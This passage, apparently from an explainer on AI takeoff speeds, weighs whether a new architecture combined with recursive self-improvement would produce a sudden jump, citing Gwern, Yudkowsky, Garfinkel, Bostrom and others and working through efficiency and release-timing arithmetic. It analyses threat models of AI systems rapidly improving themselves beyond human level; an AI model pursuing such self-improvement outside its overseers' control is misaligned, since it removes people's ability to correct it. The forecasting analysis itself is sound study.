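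A breakthrough can even keep progress smooth. In a comment that Alexander quotes, the writer Gwern describes progress as "stacked sigmoids", S-shaped curves that start slowly, rise steeply and level off. Each paradigm follows one such curve, and the overall trend continues only because somebody finds the next paradigm in time. On this view, the transformer helped keep language models on their trend. Anyone who forecasts smooth progress over several decades is arguably counting on more such discoveries.

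A breakthrough during recursive self-improvement contradicts gradual takeoff if it is large, works almost fully in small, cheap tests, and stays with one group. A team could then perfect the design in private and scale it up to a large number of chips in a single step, so the best system in use the week before would be nothing like the new one.

Changing any of these conditions makes the step smaller. If a 100-fold gain in efficiency arrives in one release, that release equals about two and a half years of progress at a rate of 6-fold a year. If the first version is poor and the gain is spread over ten releases, each 1.6 times as efficient as the last, each release equals about three months of progress.

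A design whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, can have the same effect, but only if companies have to wait for more chips. If they already own the chips, the whole gain could come with the first large training run.

Gradual takeoff is also more likely if several groups have the idea for the new architecture. Five companies that each released a new model every three months, at evenly spaced times, would together release one about every 18 days, whereas a single company that kept its work secret for a year would reveal a year's progress in one day.

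Finally, developers might add the new component to existing systems, as they did with mixtures of experts. The website Reducing Suffering argues that a huge breakthrough in one dimension usually affects only a small part of the whole. In its example, if one of an economy's 100 equally important components grew tenfold, the total would rise by 9%. This argument holds when the components' contributions add up, but not in Bostrom's case of the missing insight, where one weak component holds back all the others.

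### Does a jump need both events at once?

In 2021 Yudkowsky, who expects the sharpest break, listed three things that might set the decisive system apart: it would be the first to keep improving with more computation, the first to acquire a general core of intelligence, or the first to push the feedback loop past its threshold. He joined them with "and/or", so he didn't make the converse claim that discontinuous takeoff requires a breakthrough and self-improvement to coincide. He also warned readers not to treat any one of his scenarios as the foundation of his whole view.

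According to *Sudden emergence*, Ben Garfinkel coined the term "sudden emergence" for a jump to extremely capable AI from systems that had mattered very little. In an "explosive aftermath", by contrast, the rapid change comes after AGI. People who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean. Finding a missing insight could cause sudden emergence before AI did any research. Feedback could cause an explosive aftermath without a new architecture, as it does in Burtsev's simulations.

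A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Someone could argue that only an insight combined with feedback would produce both a real jump and a superintelligence soon afterwards. The insight might produce a jump to roughly human level and no further, and takeoff means going far beyond that. Feedback could cover the rest of the distance, but strictly speaking it would do so in steps.

Even this version has exceptions. In Byrnes's scenario, a small human team makes the whole advance with little help from AI. A discovery made years after self-improvement had stalled could also cause a jump, because there would already be plenty of chips and a largely idle workforce of AI researchers that could start improving the new design on the day it worked.
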